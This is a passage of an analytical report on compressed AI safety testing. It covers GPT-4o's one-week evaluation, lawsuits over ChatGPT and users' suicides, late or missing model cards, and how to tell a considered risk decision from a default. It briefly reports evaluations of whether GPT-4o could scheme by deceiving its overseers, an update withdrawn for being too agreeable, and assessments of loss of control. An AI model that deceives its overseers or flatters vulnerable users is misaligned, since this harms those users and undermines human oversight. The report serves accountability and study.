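- In the fourth, 65 people used near-final versions through the iPhone app, as customers would.

This work began about ten weeks before the launch, so GPT-4o's safety testing as a whole took more than one week. But OpenAI asked these testers to concentrate on speech, and they continued for about six weeks after the text version went public. Because OpenAI did not date the phases, outsiders can't tell how much of the work informed the decision to launch.

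Two outside groups, METR and Apollo Research, tested GPT-4o for dangerous abilities only after its text launch on May 13, so their findings could not have affected the decision to launch. METR tested the model on 86 long tasks in software, research and hacking, and found no significant improvement over GPT-4. Apollo Research concluded that GPT-4o was probably incapable of catastrophic scheming, which means deceiving its overseers to pursue a goal of its own, with disastrous results.

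The findings support the representative's view that the week of testing produced the right answer. GPT-4o solved no college-level hacking tasks, so it was far from being able to break into well-defended systems. Its persuasion result was close to the boundary between low and medium, a full grade below the point at which OpenAI would have had to withhold it. But a test too short to find anything would also have produced low grades. METR's later work and the staff's expectation beforehand are what make it unlikely that the testing missed something serious.

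### What the lawsuits claim

The Raines sued OpenAI and Altman on August 26, 2025. In the original filing, *Complaint* (2025), their lawyers at Edelson PC accused Altman of knowingly speeding up the launch while bypassing safety procedures. The Raines also sued ten unidentified employees who had allegedly authorized the shortened tests or overridden advice to delay, and ten unidentified investors who had allegedly pressed for speed.

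The amended complaint gives more detail, alleging that OpenAI had planned to release GPT-4o later in 2024, but that Altman moved the launch up to May 13 after learning that Google would present its new Gemini model on May 14. To meet the earlier date, OpenAI allegedly cut "months of planned safety evaluation" to one week, and Altman personally overruled safety staff who demanded more time for red teaming.

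The Post had already reported the single week of testing, the complaints from employees and a date that leaders had set. But it did not mention months of planned testing, and the lawyers attribute the reduction from months to a week only to unnamed "reports". The Post also did not report that Altman had refused a request for more time or that Google's event was the reason for the date. Launching a day before a rival's event looks deliberate, but OpenAI could have picked the day to upstage Google without having moved the launch forward by months.

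The complaint uses three departures from OpenAI as further support, and they are less helpful than they appear:

- **Ilya Sutskever**, a co-founder, left the day after the launch. But the Post reported that he had been absent from the company since November 2023, when he joined and then regretted an attempt to remove Altman.
- **William Saunders**, a research engineer, described "rushed and not very solid" safety work done to meet a shipping date. He had resigned in February 2024, before the GPT-4o tests, so he was describing earlier work.
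- **Jan Leike** wrote that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products". According to the Washington Examiner's *OpenAI crunched safety testing in one week to meet new product launch* (2024), he was writing about "the past years", not about this launch in particular.

The statements by Saunders and Leike are evidence that OpenAI had a habit of putting release dates first. This makes the claim about GPT-4o more believable, but neither man is a witness to what happened in the week of the tests.

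Other plaintiffs have repeated the allegation. In Tech Justice Law's *Amended Complaint* (2025), Allan Brooks, who says that ChatGPT drove him into delusions, blames an "intentional decision to curtail safety testing". Tech Justice Law's *Michael Lines v. OpenAI Complaint* (2026) and its *Complaint* over the death of Alice Carrier, a 24-year-old web developer in Montreal, both claim that Altman overruled his safety team and compressed months of safety testing into a week. Both also use the same anonymous remark about the party. The lawsuits appear to draw on the same few press reports, so their number adds little to the evidence about the launch.

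The order of events in the Carrier complaint is also wrong. Her mother's lawyers write that Altman responded to Leike's criticism by promising to do more and then rushed GPT-4o to market instead, but Leike published his criticism several days after the launch.

### Catastrophic risks and vulnerable users

The week of tests covered hacking, weapons, political persuasion and a model acting on its own, while the families are suing over suicide, delusions and emotional dependence. None of the framework's four grades measured how GPT-4o would treat a suicidal teenager who talked to it for hours a day. OpenAI would have learned nothing about that even if it had spent six months on its Preparedness evaluations. The low grades are therefore no defense to the families' claims.

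A federal judge drew a similar distinction in April 2026, in a lawsuit over harm that a ChatGPT user had allegedly done to someone else. OpenAI wanted the case put on hold for the California state proceedings. Judge Seeborg refused, partly because a failure-to-warn claim depends on which risks the company knew about, and those may differ between self-harm and harm to others, according to the Daily Journal's *OpenAI federal wrongful death suit over chatbot role won't be halted*. If knowing about one risk doesn't establish that the company knew about the other, then worries about bioweapons tests are even weaker evidence of what OpenAI knew about the danger to people in crisis.

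The Raines' lawyers do have evidence about tests for self-harm, but it concerns how OpenAI tested more than how long it spent testing. In August 2025, OpenAI published new scores for GPT-4o alongside those of its successor, GPT-5. GPT-4o scored 100% on single prompts about self-harm instructions, but 73.5% in conversations with several turns. Edelson PC infers that OpenAI had relied almost entirely on single prompts before GPT-4o's launch. OpenAI also acknowledged in August 2025 that its safeguards could become less reliable in long conversations.

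If that inference is right, another month of single-prompt tests would have kept producing perfect scores, and a longer schedule would have helped only if the team had used it to build conversational tests. But the inference may go too far, because according to the system card, red teamers in the later phases held multi-turn conversations, and self-harm was among the subjects they covered. OpenAI does not report how many of those conversations concerned suicide, how long they lasted or whether they took place before May 13.

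In early testing, OpenAI noticed that some people used language that suggested a bond with the model, such as "This is our last day together." The company described these cases as apparently benign and said it needed to study the effects over longer periods. Dependence that builds up over months is difficult to detect before release, even with a long testing schedule, so developers also have to watch for it afterwards.

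The lawyers link the rush to the harm most directly through the Model Spec, OpenAI's rulebook for how ChatGPT should behave. They say the hurried launch forced OpenAI to write contradictory rules, which told ChatGPT to refuse requests about self-harm but also to assume that users meant well. Elsewhere in the same complaint, they say OpenAI deliberately removed the old rule of refusing to discuss suicide because it wanted people to keep talking. Lawyers may argue both, but the two claims need different proof, because more time might have helped OpenAI catch a drafting mistake but would not have stopped it from carrying out a policy it wanted.

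Adam Raine began using ChatGPT regularly in September 2024, four months after GPT-4o came out, and OpenAI revised the Model Spec again in February 2025. Alice Carrier's mother says in her complaint that ChatGPT gave Alice appropriate answers about suicide throughout 2024. She blames later changes to GPT-4o, including an April 2025 update that OpenAI withdrew for being too agreeable. By that account, the version Alice was using when she died in July 2025 differed in important ways from the one OpenAI tested in May 2024.

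None of this clears OpenAI. The same hurry could have reduced both kinds of testing, and a company that rushed its most prominent safety procedure may well have rushed others. To connect the two, the families would need to show that OpenAI dropped or shortened a planned test likely to reveal the danger to vulnerable users in order to launch on May 13, and no such evidence is public.

### OpenAI's answer and the California cases

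OpenAI answered the Raines' complaint on November 25, 2025. It said ChatGPT had directed Adam Raine to crisis resources and trusted people more than 100 times, according to MLex's *OpenAI answers US chatbot safety complaint from family of Adam Raine* (2025). Stocktwits' *OpenAI Pushes Back In Teen Suicide Lawsuit* reported that OpenAI also argued his use was unauthorized because its terms barred users under 18 and conversations about suicide or self-harm. The Raines' lead lawyer, Jay Edelson, said OpenAI had ignored the evidence that it "rushed to market without full testing."

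These defenses concern how Raine used the product and the responses it gave him, so they could succeed or fail regardless of the truth about the launch. OpenAI's fullest public explanation of the launch is still what Held and the team's representative told the Post in 2024.

On February 3, 2026, a San Francisco judge granted a request to coordinate twelve lawsuits, including the Raines'. OpenAI supported the request and the Raines opposed it. The Superior Court of California's *Order Re: Petition for Coordination* (2026) paused the cases until a coordinating judge took over. Until then, nobody could file motions to force the other side to hand over evidence, but parties already exchanging evidence still had to discuss their disagreements in good faith.

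Judge Ethan Schulman now oversees the cases. According to MLex's *San Francisco judge approves leadership team for ChatGPT product liability cases* (2026), he approved a leadership team for the plaintiffs in August 2026, and the defendants include Microsoft as well as OpenAI. By December 1 the number of lawsuits had grown to 33. A central dispute is whether ChatGPT is a product or a service, according to The San Francisco Focal's *Lebanese Family Joins San Francisco Lawsuit Against OpenAI Over Teen's Suicide* (2026). OpenAI says it is a service, which would put it outside product liability law.

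Under strict product liability, the families must prove that ChatGPT was defective, but not that OpenAI was careless. Under negligence, the court has to ask what a reasonable company would have done, so OpenAI's reasons for launching after a one-week test matter much more.

On October 14, 2026, eight state attorneys general also filed separate but coordinated lawsuits accusing OpenAI of, among other things, rushing from one release to the next without enough safety testing. Bernard and Hendrix (2026) note in *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* that, with an earlier case in Florida, nine state courts will consider many of the same claims. Each case could also make internal documents public. As far as press coverage shows, the coordinated California cases had not yet made public any internal record of why OpenAI chose May 13 or how it weighed the lost testing time.

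### What the fallback plan suggests

The fallback plan is the best sign that someone considered the risk before the launch. According to the representative, the team saw the problem weeks ahead and raised it with decision-makers, and together they agreed on what OpenAI would do if the results were bad. If OpenAI had simply run out of time, it probably would not have had an earlier, tested version ready as a replacement.

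But under the plan, OpenAI would launch regardless of the test results, releasing the new version if they were good and the older one if they were alarming. Leaders may have discussed a delay in April and decided that the fallback made it unnecessary, or they may have treated the date as fixed and asked the team to work around it. The public accounts are consistent with both.

The plan also protected users only from problems that a week of testing could reveal. In the earlier example of the eight-week flaw, one week of tests reveals nothing alarming about 88% of the time, and the flawed version ships. The dry runs improved the odds somewhat, because the team didn't have to spend part of the week on setup. Results from the earlier version would have helped too, if it was similar enough to the final one, but OpenAI has not disclosed how much training separated the two versions.

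It is also unclear what would have counted as alarming. A model that could break into a power grid surely would have, but a test still half finished on the last day might not have, even though it would have left the team knowing less than planned.

The Safety Advisory Group's role is just as uncertain, because OpenAI reports that the group reviewed the results and recommended the grades but does not say when. If the group did this before May 13, it had at least a brief chance to object. It was grading a model the public was already using if it finished later. The framework's rules did not clearly prevent this, since leadership could act without the group's advice.

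Everything known about the plan comes from one anonymous employee, who described it after his colleagues had complained to a newspaper. His account may be entirely accurate, and a message from April 2024 could confirm it. Without one, outsiders don't know whether anyone wrote the plan down, how much testing OpenAI had first intended, or who chose the May 13 launch date. The Raines' lawyers didn't know who had approved the shortened tests, so they sued ten unnamed employees over them.

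## What late and missing model cards show

OpenAI published GPT-4o's system card 87 days after the launch. Since then, OpenAI, Google and xAI (Elon Musk's AI company) have each released at least one major model with a late safety report or none. A late or missing report can have different causes, though critics often take it as a sign that the company hadn't finished testing.

### Four explanations for a missing report

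If a model comes out without a card, any of these could be the reason:

| What happened | What it means for the testing | Evidence that would show it |
|---|---|---|
| The developer had not finished its tests | Managers launched without some of the results | Test results, or outside testers' access dates, from after the launch |
| The developer had finished its tests but not written them up | Managers may have seen the results, perhaps only in raw form | Dated results from before the launch, and no draft report |
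| The developer had written a report and held it back | The tests may have been thorough, but nobody outside could check | A draft from before the launch, or a company rule that sets a later publication date |
| The developer decided that the model needed no report | The tests may have been full, light or absent | A written rule older than the model, and results showing that the model fell under it |

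More than one explanation can apply to the same launch. For example, a company may have finished its own tests while an outside tester hadn't started.

Most evidence of whether a model card existed before launch stays inside the company, though some occasionally gets out by accident. On November 18, 2025, Google posted its *Gemini 3 Pro Model Card* (2025) and took it down, but someone had saved a copy. Google released the model a few hours later. If it had waited three weeks to repost the card, the saved copy would have proved that the card existed before the launch.

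### Gemini 2.5 Pro

Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro to the public on March 25, 2025, without publishing anything about its safety tests. The company called the release "experimental", but advertised the model as beating its rivals on common benchmarks and within days gave it to all of its free users. TIME put their number in the hundreds of millions.

On April 2, a spokesperson for Google DeepMind, the division that develops Gemini, told Fortune that the company had tested the model before releasing it and that a report was "forthcoming". A week later, *Google's latest AI model is missing a key safety report* (Nolan and Kahn, 2025) said the report still hadn't appeared. Tulsee Doshi, Google's head of product for Gemini, had meanwhile told TechCrunch that Google releases experimental models in a limited way to collect feedback, and that once a model goes into production, it publishes a card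 on the tests it has already run. If so, Google was holding results back under a general practice, though it had released this model to hundreds of millions of people, which is hard to call limited.

Google published a card on April 16, 22 days after the release. It had six pages by Fortune's count and eight by TIME's, with only a brief section on safety tests and no mention of outside testers. The card was consistent with two explanations from Kevin Bankston, who advises the Center for Democracy and Technology on AI governance, that Kahn and Nolan (2025) reported in *Google released safety risks report of Gemini 2.5 Pro*. He thought the short card suggested that Google hadn't finished testing before the launch and still hadn't, but he also saw a possibility that Google might have finished its tests and adopted a policy of withholding the results until every user had the model.

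On April 28, Google replaced the card with a 17-page version. Google reported "significant" but not yet dangerous improvements in areas including hacking. In its *Indicator Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2025), the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that grades AI companies on safety, counted eight pages on severe risks and half a page on outside tests in the new card. Google now mentioned "third-party external testers" but did not name them.

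A longer technical report followed in late June. Google DeepMind's *Model cards* page lists only the latest date for each card, which for Gemini 2.5 Pro is June 27, 2025. Anyone relying on that page would calculate a 94-day delay and miss the two April versions.

### The lawmakers' letter and the UK institute

On August 29, 2025, 60 British lawmakers from several parties accused Google of breaking its Seoul summit commitments, in a letter published by the campaign group PauseAI. *British lawmakers accuse Google DeepMind of 'breach of trust'* (Nolan, 2025) reports that they asked Google to count a model as deployed once the public can use it and to publish safety reports on a set timetable. They also asked it to name the outside testers for each release and give the exact dates of their work, which would have been the best evidence of whether the testing came before the launch.

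Google replied that it was keeping its commitments. It said its models undergo "rigorous safety checks, including by UK AISI", the UK AI Security Institute, and that Gemini 2.5 was "no exception". But it also told TIME that it had shared the model with the institute only after the March 25 release. The two statements are compatible because Google didn't say in the first one when the institute did its checks.

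The institute's work therefore can't have influenced the March launch. It may have influenced the preview version that Google released in April or the final version, but neither side has published dates. Google also named three private testers (Apollo Research, Dreadnode and Vaultis) about five months after the release. TIME's account doesn't show when they started testing.

The lawmakers had a stronger case about outside testers than about lateness. The Seoul commitments set no deadline for public reports, so a card that came three weeks late didn't clearly break them. But the signatories had promised to explain how outsiders, such as governments, take part in assessing risks. Google didn't answer reporters' direct questions about this in April, and PauseAI's *Google DeepMind's Broken Promises* points out that the reports Google published through June didn't answer them either.

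Google may have tested Gemini 2.5 Pro less before launch than it had tested earlier models. It had given the UK institute earlier generations of Gemini, and outside testers of Gemini 1.5 Pro had access for "a number of weeks" in 2024, according to miclchen. If the institute used to get models before release, giving it this one only afterwards reduced the coverage of the tests. That would count as compression only if the launch date was the reason. Google did write that it wanted to get the model "into more people's hands asap", but that was about extending access to free users after the launch.

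### Deep research, GPT-4.1 and Grok 4

The table below compares Gemini 2.5 Pro with other releases, including some whose reports arrived on time.

| Model or product | Released | Safety report | Delay | Developer's explanation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's deep research | Early February 2025 | February 25, 2025 | 22 days | Tested before launch, and again before a wider release |
| GPT-4.5 | February 27, 2025 | February 27, 2025 | None | Not needed |
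| Gemini 2.5 Pro | March 25, 2025 | April 16, 2025; fuller version on April 28 | 22 days; 34 days for the fuller version | "Experimental" release |
| GPT-4.1 | April 14, 2025 | None | No report planned | "Not a frontier model" |
| o3 and o4-mini | April 16, 2025 | April 16, 2025 | None | Not needed |
| Grok 4 | July 9, 2025 | August 20, 2025 | 42 days | None reported |
| GPT-5 | August 7, 2025 | August 7, 2025 | None | Not needed |
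| Gemini 3 Pro | November 18, 2025 | November 18, 2025 | None | Not needed |
| GPT-5.4 Pro | March 5, 2026 | Reportedly none by March 8, 2026 | At least 3 days | None reported |
| Gemini 4 Neon | November 18, 2026 | Not on Google's list on November 23, 2026 | At least 5 days, unless Google published a card elsewhere | None reported |

**Deep research** is a tool that searches the web and writes long reports. OpenAI first offered it to Pro subscribers. In the *Deep Research System Card* (2025), the company wrote that it had finished its safety tests and internal reviews before that launch, then did more human and automated testing of some risks before releasing the tool more widely. The card therefore covers tests from before and after the first launch, and some of its results, such as those on privacy and malicious instructions, are undated.

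A staged release is a fair reason to publish late, since one report at the end can cover everything. But Pro users had the tool for three weeks without a report.

The card's date isn't fully reliable either. The copy on OpenAI's website is still dated February 25, 2025, but one of its tables lists the three risk categories that OpenAI adopted that April, so OpenAI apparently changed the page later.

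OpenAI never published a separate model card for **GPT-4.1**. A company spokesperson said it was "not a frontier model", according to TechCrunch's *OpenAI ships GPT-4.1 without a safety report* (2025). Two days after GPT-4.1, OpenAI released the reasoning models o3 and o4-mini, which scored higher on many benchmarks. But OpenAI promoted GPT-4.1 as more capable than GPT-4o, which already had a medium risk grade for persuasion.

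The argument works for some risks. If o3 is better than GPT-4.1 at every dangerous task and still falls below the danger level, GPT-4.1 almost certainly falls below it too. Google's *Gemini 3 Flash Model Card* uses the same reasoning, citing tests of the more capable Gemini 3 Pro instead of repeating them. Google still tested Flash itself for child safety and harmful content, because a weaker model can be worse at refusing requests. In its statement about GPT-4.1, OpenAI did not specify which tests it had run.

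Customers also had a practical reason to want a report. SplxAI, a security company, spent four to five hours finding instructions that made GPT-4.1 behave securely. A member of its team told CyberScoop that many businesses would probably upgrade from GPT-4o and keep their old instructions.

xAI released Grok 4 on July 9, 2025, according to Microsoft's *Grok 4* page. Eight days later, it had not published a model card or answered Fortune's questions about one. Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety and advises xAI, said the company had tested the model for dangerous capabilities, but he gave no results. Samuel Marks, a safety researcher at the rival company Anthropic, called the missing documentation "reckless" (Nolan, 2025, *Elon Musk released xAI's Grok 4 without any safety reports*).

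xAI's *Grok 4 Model Card* (2025), dated August 20, supports part of what Hendrycks said. xAI had removed the safeguards and tested the model's knowledge of biology, chemistry and hacking. On a test of practical virology, Grok 4 scored 60% in one version and 71% in another, while human experts averaged about 22%. xAI reported that it had added filters against biological and chemical weapons requests. It did not date the tests or the filters, so outsiders can't tell whether xAI knew these scores on July 9 or whether the filters were already working.

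The late card's near-perfect refusal scores also don't show how Grok 4 behaved at its launch in July. xAI tested the versions "now available" in August, with instructions that told the model to refuse harmful requests. But it had changed Grok 4's instructions after the launch, when users noticed that the model was looking up Musk's opinions before answering political questions. Microsoft, which offers Grok 4 to its cloud customers, ran its own tests and found the model more likely to produce harmful content than others it had evaluated for the same service, though the two companies may have tested different setups.

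xAI was clearer about its next model. In xAI's *Grok 4 Fast Model Card* (2025), dated September 19, it wrote that it had evaluated the model "prior to release". A company can easily add that phrase to any card, and a false claim would be easier to challenge than silence.

### On-time reports and releases in 2026

A developer can publish a model card on time even if testers were rushed. The *GPT-4.5 System Card* (2025) and the card for o3 and o4-mini both came out on launch day, though outside testing of those models was short. According to miclchen, Anthropic described the outside testing of Claude Sonnet 4.5 as arranged at "fairly short notice".

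In these cases, outsiders got their evidence that testing was short from the model card or the testers' own reports. So a developer that publishes access dates looks worse than one that publishes none, even if both gave testers only a week.

Reports for 2026 models are harder to date. Google released four models in seven weeks that autumn, ending with Gemini 4 Neon on November 18, according to Artificial Analysis, a company that tests AI models. On November 23, Google DeepMind's list of cards included Gemini 4 Argon, dated October 13, but not Neon. The same day, Google Cloud's *Gemini Enterprise Agent Platform release notes* announced that customers could use Neon in CodeMender, a tool for finding and fixing flaws in code. Google may have published a Neon card elsewhere or been slow to update its list. The list also doesn't separate first publication from later updates, so the October date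 doesn't prove that Argon's card was on time.

OpenAI's GPT-5.4 Pro may be a more serious case. gentic.news' *OpenAI's GPT-5.4 Pro Released Without Safety Evaluations, Raising Alarm* (2026) reports that the model had no system card when it came out on March 5, 2026, although it was probably the best in the world at many dangerous tasks. If so, OpenAI couldn't have defended the omission by pointing to a stronger model, as it did with GPT-4.1. But the article is an AI-written summary of a single LessWrong post.

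xAI published its *Grok 4.20 Model Card* (2026) on April 7. Grok 4.20 can run as a single agent or as several working together, and xAI ran its tests on the single agent unless it stated otherwise. The card's existence therefore doesn't settle whether xAI tested both products equally well.

The Chinese developer DeepSeek publishes technical reports, but the Future of Life Institute found no safety evaluations in a 22-page one that it reviewed in 2025. The institute gave the company a failing grade that year and again in July 2026, along with xAI and Mistral, according to Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026). In its *AI Safety Index Report Summer 2025* (2025), the institute cautioned that China already regulates advanced AI, so Chinese companies depend less on voluntary disclosure. DeepSeek's missing results are therefore even weaker evidence of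 rushed testing than a missing card from an American company that had promised one.

### Reports that leave out promised results

A card can also appear on time but leave out assessments the developer promised. In May 2026, OpenAI published its *Frontier Governance Framework* to comply with SB 53, the California law that requires large AI developers to publish safety policies and follow them. OpenAI promised to assess each new model and assign it a risk tier from one to three in each of four categories: hacking; chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats; harmful manipulation; and loss of control, meaning that people can no longer direct or stop the AI.

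In September 2026, the Midas Project, a nonprofit that monitors AI companies, accused OpenAI of breaking the law at least three times that year. *OpenAI may have violated California's AI safety law with latest model releases* (Forlini, 2026) reports that the system cards for the GPT-5.6 preview in June, GPT-5.6 in July and GPT-6 Astra in September contained no risk tiers. OpenAI had instead graded the models under its older Preparedness Framework, which the Midas Project says doesn't assess loss of control.

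OpenAI said it was "confident" that it complied with the law. It described the Preparedness Framework as the foundation of its approach to serious risks and the newer document as an explanation of how its practices meet legal requirements.

That reply doesn't settle whether anyone at OpenAI assigned the tiers. Staff may have assigned them without publishing them, or the company may have considered the older grades sufficient. If OpenAI produced a dated internal list of tiers, the remaining dispute would be about publication. If no list exists, OpenAI skipped a step in its own policy, but that wouldn't show that it compressed testing, because assigning a tier takes little time once the tests are complete. A missing assessment of loss of control would be more serious, because it could mean that OpenAI hadn't done the tests.

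The Midas Project had made a different complaint in February, about safeguards for the programming model GPT-5.3-Codex. According to Fortune (2026), OpenAI replied that the model had completed its "full testing and governance process" and that the watchdog had misread the Preparedness Framework. OpenAI did admit that the framework's wording was "ambiguous". Vague wording in such commitments makes it harder for outsiders to identify a missing test.

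Broader studies also find large gaps in what developers report. *Who Evaluates AI's Social Impacts?* (2025) examined 186 release reports from developers and 183 post-release evaluations, and found uneven coverage of issues such as bias, privacy and environmental impact. *Most AI bots lack basic safety disclosures, study finds*, from the University of Cambridge, reports that a Cambridge-led team looked at 30 AI agents, systems that carry out tasks for users, and found formal safety and evaluation documents for only four. Many of the others may run on models that have cards, but those cards may not cover what the agents can do with their tools.

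These studies measure disclosure, which is only loosely related to how much testing a company did. In its *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026), the Future of Life Institute praised OpenAI's outside testing and fairly broad risk assessment, even though the GPT-5.6 preview card had appeared without tiers the month before. Stanford University's transparency index for 2025 scored companies in 15 areas. Stanford HAI noted in *Transparency in AI is on the Decline* that Google's card and technical report for Gemini 2.5 were significantly late. Nobody has publicly compared delays across many launches with the hours or days of testing each launch received, so the strength of the connection is unknown.

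### How strong the inference is

Invented numbers can illustrate how much evidence of compressed testing a late card could provide. Suppose that 30% of launches have compressed testing, and that the card is late for 60% of those launches and 30% of the others, perhaps because rushed teams also have less time to write.

Of 1,000 launches, 300 would have compressed testing, and 180 of those would have late model cards. The other 700 launches would produce another 210 late cards. A late card would therefore raise the probability that testing was compressed from 30% to 46% (180 of 390), and an on-time card would lower it to about 20%.

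How strongly a late card suggests compressed testing depends on the company's usual practice. If a developer publishes late regardless of how it tested, the probability of compressed testing stays at 30%. If its cards are late for only 5% of launches without compression, the probability rises to 84%.

Grok 4's missing model card is weaker evidence than it looked in July 2025, because xAI had released earlier models without publishing safety tests. *xAI's new safety framework is dreadful* describes the August document as the company's first model card. Not publishing one in July was poor practice, but it was normal for xAI. Google published Gemini 3 Pro's card on launch day, so if it did release Gemini 4 Neon without one a year later, that would be a change worth explaining.

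OpenAI departed from its usual practice with deep research, but there is a plausible innocent explanation, because the company was still testing for a wider release. GPT-4.1's missing card reflects OpenAI's view of which models need one, and is almost no evidence of how long the company tested the model.

Evidence about the tests, such as Google's admission about the UK institute, is much stronger than any of this. But we can't tell even from that admission whether someone at Google decided to launch without the institute's results or whether nobody arranged access in time.

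## How a considered risk decision differs from a default

Two hypothetical AI developers, Arden and Brook, each plan six weeks of testing for the final checkpoint of a new model. Both finish training five weeks late but keep their launch dates, which leaves one week for testing. Both complete the same 28 of 40 planned evaluations, find nothing alarming and launch.

At Arden, the head of testing goes to the chief executive as soon as she knows about the delay. She brings a list of the 12 evaluations that won't fit before launch, including a trial in which biologists attempt a long task. They discuss launching five weeks late, starting with a small group of customers, or releasing an older model instead. The chief executive decides to launch on time. He writes that there is perhaps a 2% chance that the missing tests would have revealed a serious flaw, and that he accepts that risk.

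Training at Brook slips by a week five times in a row. Each time, the testing lead moves her start date and drops whatever no longer fits. She never books the biologists because she has no firm date to offer them. The chief executive sees only a status page that lists the launch as on schedule. Afterward, nobody at Brook could say who chose one week of testing over six.

Arden made a considered risk decision. Brook's short test was an unrecorded default, although the two sets of test results look the same.

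### Five conditions

A considered risk decision must meet five conditions, and Arden's met them all: Arden had the authority to make it, knew what testing had been lost, compared alternatives, stated the remaining risk, and decided before the release.

A considered risk decision has to come from someone with the authority to decide otherwise. At OpenAI in May 2024, that was the chief executive or a designee. If the head of testing had written the whole note herself and filed it without telling anyone who could move the date, her reasoning might have been just as good, but she could not have chosen the delay she was considering.

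If Arden's chief executive had gone through every step while believing that the testers had completed 38 evaluations instead of 28, he would have accepted a different risk from the one the launch carried. This can happen without anyone lying. The Columbia Accident Investigation Board's *Report Volume I* (2003), on NASA's loss of the space shuttle Columbia that year, described how engineers had studied a foam strike on the shuttle and reported that their analysis was incomplete and uncertain. A manager condensed their presentation into a short verbal briefing for the people running the mission and left out the uncertainties. A chief executive needs to know which dangers nobody has checked, but doesn't need to understand all 40 evaluations.

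If he had treated the launch date as fixed, he could have read the list, put the risk at 2% and signed without considering anything else. He would have known how risky the launch was, but not whether the risk was worth taking. He doesn't have to calculate the cost of delay as in the earlier example, but he needs at least one real alternative. OpenAI reportedly had one for GPT-4o in its fallback plan, though delaying the launch may never have been an option.

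Someone who says "I've seen the list, I've thought about a delay, and I'm comfortable" has done everything a considered decision requires except state the remaining risk. They could mean a risk of one in a thousand or one in ten, so if the biologists finished their trial a month later, nobody could tell whether the result was worse than what the speaker had accepted. The risk can be stated without a number. "We don't know whether this model could help a novice grow a dangerous virus, and we are launching anyway" is clear enough for a colleague to object to.

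Finally, the two of them could have had the same conversation three days after the launch. By then a delay would have been impossible, and three days without incident would have made the launch seem safer. Even if their reasons were sound, those reasons would not have influenced the release. A decision made before launch can also come too late to be much of a choice, because delaying is harder once the company has announced the date.

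A decision can meet all five conditions and still be wrong. It can also take place in a conversation that nobody writes down.

### Four outcomes

Some shortened tests come from neither a considered decision nor a default. Managers can order their staff to meet a date without weighing the risk, and companies can supply their reasons later.

| Outcome | Who chose the shorter test | Whether anyone weighed the lost testing before release |
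|---|---|---|
| Considered risk decision | Someone with authority | Yes, against alternatives |
| Order to meet the date | Someone with authority, at least by implication | No |
| Unrecorded default | Nobody | No |
| After-the-fact justification | Unclear from the justification alone | Unclear from the justification alone |

Testers have to hurry under both an order and a default, but an order comes from a person who can later be asked for reasons. The Raines claim that Altman overruled safety staff who wanted more time to test GPT-4o. Even if they prove it, he may have simply ordered the team to keep to the date. To have made a considered decision, he would need to have known what the team would lose and thought about alternatives.

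A default often starts with a reasonable plan. When Brook's chief executive set the launch date, the schedule had room for six weeks of testing, so he wasn't ordering anyone to shorten it. If he reaffirmed the date after learning that training was late, he came closer to doing so.

An after-the-fact justification can follow any of the other three outcomes. Suppose a reporter asks Brook why it tested for only a week, and the company replies that new software had made a longer test unnecessary. This may be true, but nobody relied on it when Brook released the model. If Arden's chief executive had made his decision aloud and written down his reasons only after the launch, outsiders would have trouble telling his honest account from Brook's.

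### A parallel in Delaware company law

If Brook's chief executive learned two weeks before the launch that testing had shrunk and did nothing, he might have thought it over and decided to keep the date, or he might never have thought about it. The Delaware Supreme Court made a similar distinction in 1984, in a case about a car-park company.

Harry Lewis, a shareholder in Meyers Parking System, sued over its deal with Leo Fink, a 75-year-old director who owned 47% of the stock. The board had agreed to pay Fink $150,000 a year plus a bonus, even if he became unable to work, and had lent him $225,000 without interest. The court ruled that Lewis hadn't alleged enough specific facts to sue on the company's behalf without first asking the board to act, but let him amend his complaint.

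Under the business judgment rule, as Justice Moore (1984) explained in *Aronson v. Lewis*, courts presume that directors made a business decision on an informed basis, in good faith and in the honest belief that it was best for the company. Directors get this protection only if they first inform themselves of all the important information reasonably available. The rule doesn't cover directors who have abdicated their role or, "absent a conscious decision, failed to act," but it can protect a conscious decision not to act.

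A board that hears about lost tests, discusses a delay and keeps the date has therefore made a decision that a court might protect, unlike a board that never considers the matter. Moore didn't need to apply this distinction to Fink's deal, because the directors had approved it.

The rule roughly matches three of the five conditions, since it requires directors to have the power to decide, to know the relevant facts and to learn them beforehand. Moore did not separately require a comparison of alternatives or a stated remaining risk. He did require that directors have no personal financial interest in the outcome, which the five conditions leave out. A gain they share with all shareholders doesn't count. Directors who expect an early launch to raise the share price can therefore keep the rule's protection, even if the public bears most of the danger.

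The parallel stops there, because the rule concerns whether directors are liable for harming their company, not whether a product is safe. Directors lose its protection if they are grossly negligent, which is worse than ordinary carelessness, so a court could protect a decision that a safety engineer would call careless.

Directors who lose the rule's protection aren't automatically liable either. H2O's *Marchand v. Barnhill*, part of a free legal casebook, explains that plaintiffs who sue over a failure to oversee the company must show bad faith, which is hard. Directors still have some reason to ask questions, because according to H2O's *Stone v. Ritter*, a Delaware judge suggested in 1996 that they could be liable if their company had no reporting system. But although Delaware law distinguishes a considered decision from a default, a board that has such a system and never hears about shortened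 tests may be about as safe from its shareholders as one that debated them.

### Challenger and the drift of recorded decisions

On the cold morning of January 28, 1986, the space shuttle Challenger exploded 73 seconds after takeoff and killed its crew of seven. Rubber seals called O-rings had failed to hold back hot gas in one of the booster rockets. NASA had known about problems with the seals for years, and had formally reviewed them and accepted the risk.

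The sociologist Diane Vaughan began studying the disaster believing that managers had broken safety rules to keep to the schedule. *Risk in the rules* (Davies, 1996) reports that she changed her mind after about six months with the hearing transcripts. The actions she had taken for violations were "completely consistent with NASA rules", and she concluded that the presidential commission on the disaster had made the same mistake. She also thought hindsight would distort people's memories of such a public event, so before interviewing NASA staff she spent years reading documents from the period.

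Vaughan called her finding the "normalization of deviance". The Columbia investigators adopted the idea in their report, which explains how the process worked. The report isn't independent support for the idea, though, because Vaughan largely wrote the chapter that adopted it, according to *Critical Issues in the History of Spaceflight*.

NASA's original shuttle design did not allow for hot gas eroding the O-rings. When this first happened, engineers studied the damage and concluded that the joint could tolerate it, and the shuttle kept flying. After that, they took similar erosion as a sign that the joint was behaving as predicted. Each time worse erosion didn't end in disaster, they widened the range they considered normal. Retro Report, a documentary news organization, recounts that NASA waived its O-ring requirements instead of halting flights to redesign the joint.

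In January 1985, a shuttle launched after three unusually cold nights, and gas got past the first seal and reached the second. Engineers first saw this as a strong warning, then played it down because the second seal was undamaged and Florida was unlikely to get that cold again. They wanted better data on how the seals behaved in the cold, but the work had low priority. A month before Challenger's last flight, NASA closed the issue in its problem-reporting system.

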